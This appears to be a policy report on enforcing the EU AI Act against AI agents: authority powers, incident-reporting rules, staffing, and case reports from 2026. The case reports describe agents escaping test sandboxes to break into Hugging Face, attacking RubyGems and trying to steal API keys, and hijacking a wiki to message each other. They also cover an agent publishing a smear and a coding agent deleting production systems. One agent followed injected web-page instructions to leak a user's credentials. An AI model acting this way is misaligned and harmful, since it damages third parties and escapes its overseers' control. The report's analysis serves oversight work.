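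Article 75(2) applies to general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as an office agent that can rank job applicants. If national authorities have sufficient reason to consider such a system non-compliant, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it, and they must tell the other authorities.

### What the AI Office can do that others may not

The AI Office has every power on the 2019 list for the systems it supervises, and Articles 75a to 75c add to them. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the additions specify, complement and frame the general powers, and the AI Office may not use a related general power to get around their limits. Some of the additions therefore protect companies, while others would be very useful to an authority investigating an agent.

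The most useful power is an order to retain data. Under Article 75a(6), the AI Office can require a company to keep all data and documents that the Office deems necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order takes little work and prevents the loss of logs while other issues are in dispute. Article 14(4) contains no express equivalent for national authorities. They can demand the logs at once or arrive unannounced, and copy them in either case, but they must first know who holds the logs and roughly what to look for. A retention order is most valuable in the first days, when an authority does not yet know either.

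The AI Office can also order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. During an inspection, its officials may question staff, record the answers and seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. The 2019 list includes powers for national inspectors to enter premises and demand information, but does not include interviews or seals. Because the list is a minimum, national law may provide for both.

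Under Article 75c(5), the AI Office can also impose a daily penalty on a company for as long as it refuses to submit to an investigation, answer a formal information request or carry out a corrective order. The maximum is 5% of average daily income or turnover. On the usual reading, a company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could owe up to €500,000 for each day of delay.

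Whether national authorities have something similar depends on the country. The amended Article 99(1) leaves penalties "and other enforcement measures" to the member states. Dutch administrative law, for example, has long allowed authorities to attach a recurring penalty to an order, and German authorities can impose coercive fines. National law, not the AI Act, provides both powers and sets their maximum amounts and procedures.

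Under Article 75c, a company that ignores an order from the AI Office can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets an EU-wide fine for giving national authorities misleading information, but it relies largely on national law to penalise companies that simply refuse to answer them.

The AI Office and national authorities also differ in two smaller ways. Article 75b allows the AI Office to accept a company's promises, make them binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them. This could suit agents, since a provider might commit to requiring human approval for payments above a certain amount. The AI Office may also reclaim the full cost of its enforcement, including staff costs, from a company that broke the rules. A national authority may do so only if its government has authorised it.

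The Commission's procedural rules on limitation periods and companies' access to the case file were also still a draft in November 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

Only the AI Office supervises the models themselves. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate in steps. The AI Office can first demand documents from a model's developer, then evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and finally require changes or a withdrawal from the market.

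This leaves people who deal with agents unevenly protected. If a model company's own agent pays the wrong accounts, the AI Office could order the company to preserve its data the next morning. If a start-up's agent makes the same mistake, the Dutch authority can ask for documents, but the firm may not have kept them.

### Reporting serious incidents

The powers described so far depend on the authority already knowing about the incident. Article 73 of the Act is supposed to provide that knowledge by requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

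Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists them:

- a death, or grave damage to somebody's health
- critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, being disrupted in a serious and irreversible way
- a breach of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

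DLA Piper reports that industry has widely criticized these terms as vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raised the related problem that it is hard to judge uniformly when an incident counts as serious. In the invoice agent example, the forty suppliers who did not get their money have suffered a real loss, but "serious harm to property" suggests physical damage, such as a burnt warehouse. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on reporting looks at how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is.

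The European Union's *Article 73* sets the deadlines. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. It goes to the authority of the state where the incident occurred, so the rule depends on the incident having a location.

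Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider and then the authority. Taylor Wessing notes that in the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule constrains providers that update their agents every few days, but it is useful because the next update would otherwise replace the version that caused the harm.

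The authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. A company normally gets ten working days to be heard, so an authority that wants to stop an agent in time will routinely have to rely on the exception for urgent cases.

Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A similar rule covers medical devices.

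The duty to report under Article 73 has no practical effect yet. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, because the AI Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and for now no system legally counts as one. A lawyer could argue that the legislators would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted to suspend it, but an authority is unlikely to base a fine on that argument when the Commission disagrees. Even after December 2027, some providers will not have to report, because the exemption for older high-risk systems also covers this duty.

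In the meantime, authorities may learn of some incidents indirectly. Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules have required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of products with digital elements, which can include software agents. These reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so an AI authority learns of them only if someone passes them on. If an agent pays a fraudster because of a deceptive e-mail, that may not count as a security incident.

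The guidance is late as well. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came out on 26 September, with a consultation until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk rules has removed most of the urgency.

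### The separate duty of model developers

Developers of the most capable models already have a duty to report serious incidents, whether or not their systems are classified as high-risk. The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of these models to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. It is not obvious who decides what is appropriate, so a national authority cannot count on receiving a copy. The Commission's separate template for these reports makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's draft guidance on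 Article 73 does not cover this duty, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes.

The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that model developers can follow to show compliance. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories and Meta as the most prominent absentee. Signatories promise a first report within two days if their model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. Article 73 has no category for such breaches, although an agent's escape from its developer would be one. Signatories also promise updates at least every four weeks until they resolve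 the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The definition in Article 3(49) weakens the reporting duty because it refers to a malfunctioning AI system and to harm that has already happened. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that a July 2026 incident with OpenAI's models was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### One system and one cause

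Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system, one occurrence and one cause. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact. They point to pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which began reacting to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers. No single system failed, so no provider had an obvious failure to report. They also cite an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for its model Claude. None of the tasks alone would have given anyone a reason to file a report. They want the final guidance to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events, and to open a reporting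 channel for users, researchers and whistleblowers.

The Commission does not seem to have answered publicly, but the Act gives part of the answer. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system leads to "indirectly", and a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report. If two companies' agents together cause a blackout, both providers may have to report it, even if neither agent was the sole cause. Anyone can also complain to an authority, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report infringements of the Act. But each provider sees only its own agent, which may have worked as intended. A provider that sees no sign of a malfunction will not file a report, however broadly the Commission defines causation.

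Another problem is that most of the examples involve software that is not on the Act's high-risk list, such as a program that sets fuel prices or a general coding agent that hackers misuse. Article 73 would not cover these incidents even if the Commission adopted every suggestion, because guidance can interpret the list but cannot add to it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also overstate the guidance's force by calling it legally binding. Their case is strongest for critical infrastructure, where they imagine false data spreading through networked AI systems that control a power grid. Such systems can be high-risk, the two-day deadline would apply, and several operators would each have only part of the explanation. The Commission has until December 2027 to tell those operators what to do with the parts they hold.

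## How many people do the work

In June 2026 the Belgian and Dutch authorities in the invoice example had no legal mandate yet. According to the Future of Life Institute, Belgium had only a coalition agreement that pointed to its postal and telecoms regulator, and the Netherlands had a draft law that would divide the work among ten bodies. Of the three countries where suppliers went unpaid, Spain and Ireland had authorities in place. Poland's parliament was still voting on its bill, so a supplier in Warsaw could not yet complain to a national authority under the AI Act.

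### Which authorities count as designated

In its June count, the Institute listed nine states as complete, twelve as partial and six as having nothing in place. Its definition of "partial" is broad, covering states with only one of the two authorities that the Act requires, a pending bill, or just an announcement. Spain, which set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, therefore shares a category with Portugal, where a secretary of state had announced that the telecoms regulator would do the job. Spain lacked only the notifying authority, which oversees certification bodies and matters little once an agent has caused harm. The six states with nothing in place were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

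Germany has since joined the complete states, bringing the total to ten if no other country has changed category. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, consented on 10 July, and the Federal Law Gazette published it on 28 July. The next day, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it had become the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office, four days before most of the Act's remaining rules began to apply.

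Other surveys use different definitions, so their totals are hard to compare. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separates authorities that governments have designated from those that appear only in a draft law or other formal communication. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study from 2025, covers announced, proposed and designated authorities together. The European Commission lists only single points of contact. Three of the eight names on its list in April 2026 (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) carried an asterisk because the national decision was still pending. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had no contact listed, although the Institute counts all four as complete and the Danish law had been in force since August 2025.

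The most recent and least precise count comes from *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), which maps 72 bodies in 30 countries (the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as of September. It classes 41 of them as market surveillance authorities. Primary sources such as laws and decrees back 60 of the 72 entries. But the paper lists Austria and Belgium as having a central AI authority, when neither had appointed one by June, so the database seems to include bodies that are likely to do the work as well as those legally appointed to do it. The figure of 41 also looks low, since Ireland alone has designated 15.

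At the other extreme, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, takes its total from a list of notified authorities that the EU published. A list that long presumably includes many local product inspectorates that will seldom deal with an AI system.

Governments did much better at naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights. All 27 had done so by June, and the number of bodies ranged from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain. These bodies already existed, and naming them did not require a new law or a decision about which ministry would pay.

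A country without a market surveillance authority for AI still has some supervision. When Austrian members of parliament asked how AI in credit scoring and hiring was being checked, the government replied that the AI Act supplements existing supervision, such as financial regulation, and that the Act's high-risk requirements did not apply yet. Both points are correct, but the Act's bans were already in force, and Austria had no market surveillance authority to enforce them.

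### What Article 70 requires

Article 70(3) of the Act requires member states to give the authorities they designate adequate technical, financial and human resources and the necessary infrastructure. The authorities must have enough permanently available staff, with combined expertise in AI technology, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Member states must reassess these resource and staffing needs every year.

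The article sets no minimum number of staff, but seven fields of expertise are a lot for an office with three people working on AI. The duty applies to each authority a state designates, so Ireland's 15 bodies would each need access to expertise in all seven fields. The Irish government planned a National AI Office, due by August 2026, to coordinate them, and a shared pool of specialists there would be the obvious way to comply.

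Under Article 70(6), governments also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025, and every two years after that, on the money and staff of their authorities and whether these were adequate. Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, reminded them of this in a June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The letter's annex has several detailed questions about how states chose their market surveillance authorities. It has one sentence on resources, which repeats the wording of the Act. It asks how notifying authorities will secure enough people with expertise in information technology, AI and law, but there is no matching question about the authorities that would investigate an incident.

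No government appears to have published its report, and the Commission does not appear to have published a summary. The August 2025 reports cannot have been very informative, because most states had not yet chosen the authorities they were reporting on. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring apply.

### Germany's new posts

Germany has published the fullest figures. The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill the government sent to parliament in March, estimates how many new posts most of the federal bodies involved would need. In June a parliamentary committee added two more posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, according to a Bundestag document. The table includes them.

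| Body | New specialist posts | Of which in the highest career grade | Yearly cost, with equipment and overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 35.2 | 24 | €6.6 million |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | 11 | €2.5 million |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 | 5 | €1.5 million |
| Federal data protection commissioner | about 5 (estimated from cost) | – | €1.0 million |
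| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | 1 | €1.0 million |

The Bundesnetzagentur would need another 9.8 posts for support work such as personnel and IT. The government gave no estimate for BaFin, the financial supervisor, which recovers its costs from the firms it supervises. The specialist posts in the table add up to about 66. *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a press release by the digital industry association Bitkom, similarly gives "just over 60" additional staff, but it came out before the two extra posts were added.

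These figures are estimates of need, and the bill did not create the posts. The government intended the ministries to cover the extra staff and money from their own budgets and left the details to later budget rounds. On 26 August, four weeks after the law took effect, Moraht (2026) reported in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the government planned no further posts for the part of the Bundesnetzagentur that supervises digital services and platforms. She called the gap between staff and calculated need huge. The AI Act accounts for only part of the gap, because the agency has also taken on the Digital Services Act and the Data Act and will soon take on the rules on political advertising. But the gap suggests that people who already had other work are doing much of the AI supervision in Germany.

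Even with 35 specialists, the Bundesnetzagentur could assign only some of them to investigations, because it also has to run the contact point, the complaints office, a coordination and competence centre and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under official guidance. It also hosts an independent chamber for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, migration and the courts. Suppose a third of the specialists investigate, and each agent case occupies three of them for four months. The agency could then handle about a dozen cases a year. These proportions are guesses, but reaching a hundred cases would require very generous assumptions.

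Most of the expected work falls outside the federal bodies. The government estimated the yearly cost to public administration at €49.0 million, of which €33.1 million falls on the states and municipalities. At the Bundesnetzagentur's rates, the €33.1 million would pay for between 175 and 300 people, depending on whether equipment and overheads are included. Each of the 16 states will decide in its own budget whether to hire them. KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), the comments of an association of German AI companies, lists this fragmentation first among its criticisms of the draft. The complaint is also fair from an enforcement perspective, because two or three new people in each state office will find it hard to build up experience with agents.

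The estimates also predate the AI Omnibus, which cut the workload by postponing the high-risk rules and moving supervision of some providers to the AI Office. The Bundesnetzagentur may therefore not need all 35 specialists in 2027. The bill provides for a later evaluation, after which the government may adjust the numbers.

### New agencies and extra duties

Comparable figures are hard to find for Spain, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Denmark and Finland. The Institute's register does record whether a country created a new body or gave the task to existing ones, which indicates roughly where the staff will come from.

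Spain created its agency for AI, so the staff have no older duties. Poland's bill would also create a new body, a commission on the development and safety of AI. Most of the other countries extend the mandates of existing bodies. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency, and Lithuania chose its communications regulator. Denmark gave the main role to its agency for digital government and smaller roles to the data protection authority and the court administration. The Dutch draft, like Finland, uses sectoral authorities, which the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure would coordinate. Hungary designated a minister.

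A government that extends an existing regulator's mandate to cover AI gets investigators who know their sector and have carried out inspections. A Finnish medicines inspector, for example, already knows how to demand documents. The drawback is that nobody can see how much time the staff spend on AI. An authority with 300 staff may have assigned thirty people to the Act, or one lawyer for one day a week, and the register would list one designated authority in either case.

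Cabas Arráiz found that about two thirds of the 30 countries distribute the work among sectoral bodies under a coordinator. Some borderline cases are debatable, such as the Netherlands, which is classed as centralised despite its ten planned authorities. Countries still clearly prefer to use existing bodies, which makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to know how many people work on AI in Europe's national authorities.

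The Future of Life Institute's inventory *The AI Act* lists 88 responsibilities that the law gives member states, including 18 tasks for setting up the system of governance. An authority with few staff has to do much of this work before it opens its first case.

### The AI Office's 145 people

The AI Office is better documented, though press reports give confusingly different figures for its size. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that it had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026. In the same article, Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, said about 35 staff worked on enforcement. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave a figure of 36 people in its headline. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported that the EU was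 rolling out a new team of 38. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 145 | All staff of the AI Office |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team |
| About 35 | Touzet's estimate of enforcement staff, close to the size of either team alone |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates the most advanced models, according to The Next Web |
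| 38 | The AI safety team in July, according to the Commission |
| 38 | Additional posts that the Commission requested for 2027 |
| About 40 | The AI safety unit in late September |

Most of the differences disappear when the two teams are counted separately. The figures of 36, 38 and about 40 almost certainly describe the same unit, which tests models and assesses their risks, with slightly different dates or methods of counting. The regulation and compliance team has 34 people, and a case against a company would need both teams. Together they have 72 people, half of the AI Office. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website, treats the 36 as the EU's entire enforcement staff, which is wrong even for Brussels and ignores the national authorities.

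The safety team and the requested reinforcement both number 38 by coincidence. The official told Soares that the additional posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil's article gives the impression that the new people were about to start work. The negotiated budget, the Council of the EU's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026), went to ministers for approval in mid-November. It is not clear whether the posts stayed in the budget. If they did, the new staff will arrive in 2027 at the earliest. The 38 posts are fewer than the 53 that the Commission had estimated for central supervision, and may be a first instalment.

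The Next Web reported that five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May to warn that the AI Office's planned growth did not match its tasks. An open letter went further, calling for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders. If that figure refers to the unit with 36 people, the unit would more than quadruple in size.

Germany's federal bodies would have almost as many AI specialists as the AI Office's two enforcement teams, but the comparison is misleading. The AI Office's staff are already in their jobs and focus on a few dozen companies at most. Some of the German posts are hypothetical, and together they would cover every AI system in the country that a federal body is responsible for.

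### Pay, skills and access

Germany expects each specialist post to cost about €111,000 a year at the Bundesnetzagentur and about €116,000 at the Federal Office for Information Security. These are costs to the employer, so salaries are lower. Leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times as much, and a public body that ties pay to grade and seniority cannot match them.

Investigating an agent incident usually doesn't require someone who can train a model. To find out why the invoice agent paid a fraudster, an authority needs people who can read logs, reproduce a failure and judge whether the software firm's permission settings were reasonable. Software engineers and security specialists do similar work in ordinary companies, and some of them would take a secure job in Bonn. But all the member states are looking for the same people at about the same time, and so are the companies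 that now have to comply with the Act.

It is also unclear how many of the new posts are meant for engineers. The German government broke them down by career grade, and the highest grade normally requires a master's degree, which could be in law or computer science. While the bill was still in parliament, the government told the Bundestag that it could not yet say which staff, with which qualifications, would take on the Bundesnetzagentur's AI tasks. Existing employees could take further training if needed. The best evidence of technical staff, though indirect, is that 21 of the roughly 66 posts are at the two offices that specialise in information technology and security. Neither office is on the bill's list of market surveillance authorities, so they will presumably advise the authorities that decide.

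Outside help can make up for some missing skills. For example, German authorities may call on the EU's panel of scientific experts. Bitkom wants the authorities to use AI extensively and doubts that 60 people could otherwise cope. Its members include companies that the authorities will supervise, and it worries more about slow procedures delaying products than about too few inspections. Its suggestion is still sensible, because a model can search a long action log for the moment when a bank account number changed, and an inspector can then check that passage.

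More staff would not solve every problem, because regulators also need companies to cooperate. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Its evaluators were presumably among the best qualified in any European authority. A national inspector who asks an American developer for the records of one customer's agent is in a weaker position.

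No one knows how many cases will come, either. The number should be low now, because the reporting duty for high-risk systems has no practical effect and few people know they can complain. From December 2027, both may change within a few months. An authority that waits for cases before hiring will be short of staff for the first year or so, but a finance ministry will be reluctant to fund inspectors before there are cases.

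### Concentrating on a few providers

Touzet accepts that the AI Office is small, so she wants its staff to concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models, and to start before a major incident forces them to. Her organisation was among those behind a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, and she expects the first three to six months to shape how the rules are enforced for years.

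This is convincing for the AI Office, because few companies develop the most capable models. Soares lists only eight by name in connection with the code of practice. With 72 people in the two teams, the AI Office could assign several to each developer to get to know its products and staff. A change to a model reaches every agent built on it, so a single correction can protect customers across the EU. But the AI Office also supervises the agents that these companies sell, and each company may have many of them.

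National authorities find the advice harder to follow, because the organisations they deal with include every furniture maker, hospital or accountant that uses an agent. They can still choose to concentrate on the software firms that sell agents to thousands of customers. If the Dutch authority had tested the ten most widely used invoice agents, it might have noticed that one of them searched the mailbox for a new account number after a failed payment, and the firm selling it could have corrected this for all its customers at once. Such testing would take a few capable people a few months.

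It would not have helped if the furniture maker had caused the loss by giving a sound agent unlimited access to its bank account. Mistakes of that kind occur one company at a time, and an authority learns of them mostly through complaints. AI Founders tells Czech companies to expect enforcement that follows complaints, with little risk of a random audit, in the next few years. Its figure for the EU's staff is wrong, but the prediction is plausible for most national authorities, whose choice of cases would then depend on who complains.

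## Case reports: agent incidents and how regulators responded

An authority that relies on complaints needs someone to know that an agent caused the damage. In May 2026 the maintainers of RubyGems, a public library of free software, closed it to new members for four days because of a large number of malicious uploads. Four months later, outside researchers traced the uploads to OpenAI's agents. Other incidents in 2026 also came to light indirectly, and the European Commission heard of several from the companies themselves.

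### Agents in ordinary use

In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a production environment, the running copy of a service that customers depend on. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that a 13-hour regional outage followed at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon had both made the agent and used it, so it presumably needed no outside help to find the cause.

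No AI authority seems to have taken part, and in December 2025 hardly any could have. Most EU countries had not finished designating theirs, the AI Office did not yet supervise AI systems, and a coding agent is not high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers to report significant outages of their services in the EU and to name the likely cause. If the outage reached European customers, a cybersecurity authority may have a report that mentions the agent, but nobody responsible for the AI Act would see it unless someone passed it on. Today the AI Office would be responsible for supervising Kiro if Amazon had also developed the model inside it.

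In February 2026 a volunteer on a software project rejected a contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for building personal agents. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, nobody had told it to. The article harmed one person's reputation, and because it was public, the victim could detect the harm without a regulator. Finding the person who started the agent is harder, since anyone can open an account on a software site under an invented name. If that person ran the agent privately, the victim will have to rely on the civil courts, the police or a data protection authority.

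Gardhouse and Oueslati also describe an attacker who hid instructions in a web page. An agent browsing for its user followed them and sent the user's login details to an outside server. Such a user would probably report a stolen password, and neither she nor the police would have much reason to suspect the agent.

### An abandoned wiki and a software library

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that they wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months and used the site to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own, but Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

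The company classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developer did not intend. According to Euronews (2026), the company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases.

Two days after the confirmation, the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU was "fully aware of the incident" and had "indeed received an incident report", according to AFP. Reuters and The Next Web took this to be a report about the wiki, but Euractiv's later article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that OpenAI never reported the wiki. Regnier may have meant the report on the Hugging Face breach, described below, or Euractiv may have misread him. The date the report arrived or the legal provision behind it might have settled the matter, but Regnier declined to give the date and, as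 Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the Commission did not name the provision.

The RubyGems attack did cause measurable harm. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the site suspended new registrations for four days from 12 May and that its operator, Ruby Central, removed more than 500 malicious files. Constantin's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that researchers who later investigated put the number of packages at about 2,000 and said the agents had also tried to steal API keys, which programs use like passwords to access other services. The two counts probably measure different things, since Ruby Central may not have judged every package malicious.

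The maintainers noticed the attack at once but did not know whose agents were behind it until the researchers published their account on 11 September, 122 days after the registrations closed. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the site, but said they did so for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm any attempt to exploit vulnerabilities. Several days after the first reports, OpenAI was still investigating the researchers' findings, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

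On 18 September, a week after the researchers' publication, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI may not have known in May what its agents were doing. That would explain why it filed no report over the summer, but not why it filed none in the week after publication.

### Hugging Face

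Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems and carried out the whole attack by itself. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

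OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face, apparently without a human telling them to. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to one.

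*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small Pakistani technology site, gives the most detailed figures on the damage. It reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The Brussels Times also reports hundreds of agents, so the order of magnitude is probably right. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have entered their systems. This last figure matters most for regulators because it came ten weeks after OpenAI's first statement, and an authority that had closed its file in August would have counted only one victim.

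Hugging Face detected the breach itself, and attribution took five days. This was faster than in the RubyGems case, probably because OpenAI had its own records of the test and recognised its models in Hugging Face's announcement. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The public cannot check whether OpenAI met it, because the period runs from the day the company learned of its model's involvement. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

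### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's statement led other companies to check their own tests. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 earlier runs. According to Faisal, it found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the models connected to the internet when they were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic notified the partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published the findings on 30 July.

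By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. The assessment leaves out a further case that testers for the UK government had reported.

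In August 2026, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported a similar incident at Meta. Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three outside firms during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model looked up information on the internet and guessed login details, assuming that the exercise allowed this.

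| Incident | Who noticed it | Time until the developer's name was public | What the Commission received |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Several months | A report of unknown date, according to most accounts; none, according to Euractiv |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | The maintainers noticed the attack, researchers its origin | Four months | No formal report by 18 September |
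| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Five days | A report from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic, in its own review | Anthropic named itself | A briefing before publication |

### What national authorities could do

Reporting on these cases focuses on the Commission and mentions little action by national authorities in the EU. This is weak evidence that they were idle, because data protection authorities do not normally announce the breach notifications they receive, and national cybersecurity teams often help victims in confidence.

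National market surveillance authorities had hardly any legal basis to act in the test cases. Only the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. An agent in a laboratory test has no deployer in Germany or France for a national inspector to visit, and nobody has sold it there. If the owner of the German wiki had complained to the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency could have forwarded the complaint to Brussels and perhaps told the owner which other offices to try.

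Data protection authorities are better placed, because the GDPR applies whether or not anyone has put a product on the market. If the four private repositories or the 41 machines at Hugging Face held personal data of people in the EU, the company may have had to notify a data protection authority. The authority could then also have asked OpenAI what its agents had copied. Cybersecurity teams could have helped Ruby Central or Hugging Face secure their systems, whether the attacker was a person or an agent. But neither data protection authorities nor cybersecurity teams are responsible for examining whether the developer should have run the test that way.

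The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, moved at about the same pace as Brussels. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 14 October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A non-profit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. European victims could in principle bring similar suits at home without waiting for a regulator.

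### The AI Office from August to December

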